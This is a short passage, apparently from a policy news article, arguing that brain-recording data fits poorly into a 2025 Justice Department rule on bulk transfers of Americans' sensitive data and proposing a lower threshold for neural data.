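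Brain data needs different rules because it does not fit easily into the export categories of "commodities, software, or technology", as Lucille Nalbach Tournas of the Institute of Neuroethics pointed out in her conference slides. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and five other countries. For health data, the rule applies to collections covering more than 10,000 people. A maker of consumer headphones that record brain activity could exceed that number within a year, while a company with a few dozen implant patients would fall far below it, even though its recordings might be the most detailed in the world.

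The same rule covers any amount of data that a seller markets as coming from US government employees, including members of the armed forces. Recordings from the Air Force's study with Neurable might qualify if someone offered them for sale under that description. A lower threshold for neural data would protect patients as well as troops, without delaying treatment as long as doctors could still share recordings for medical care.
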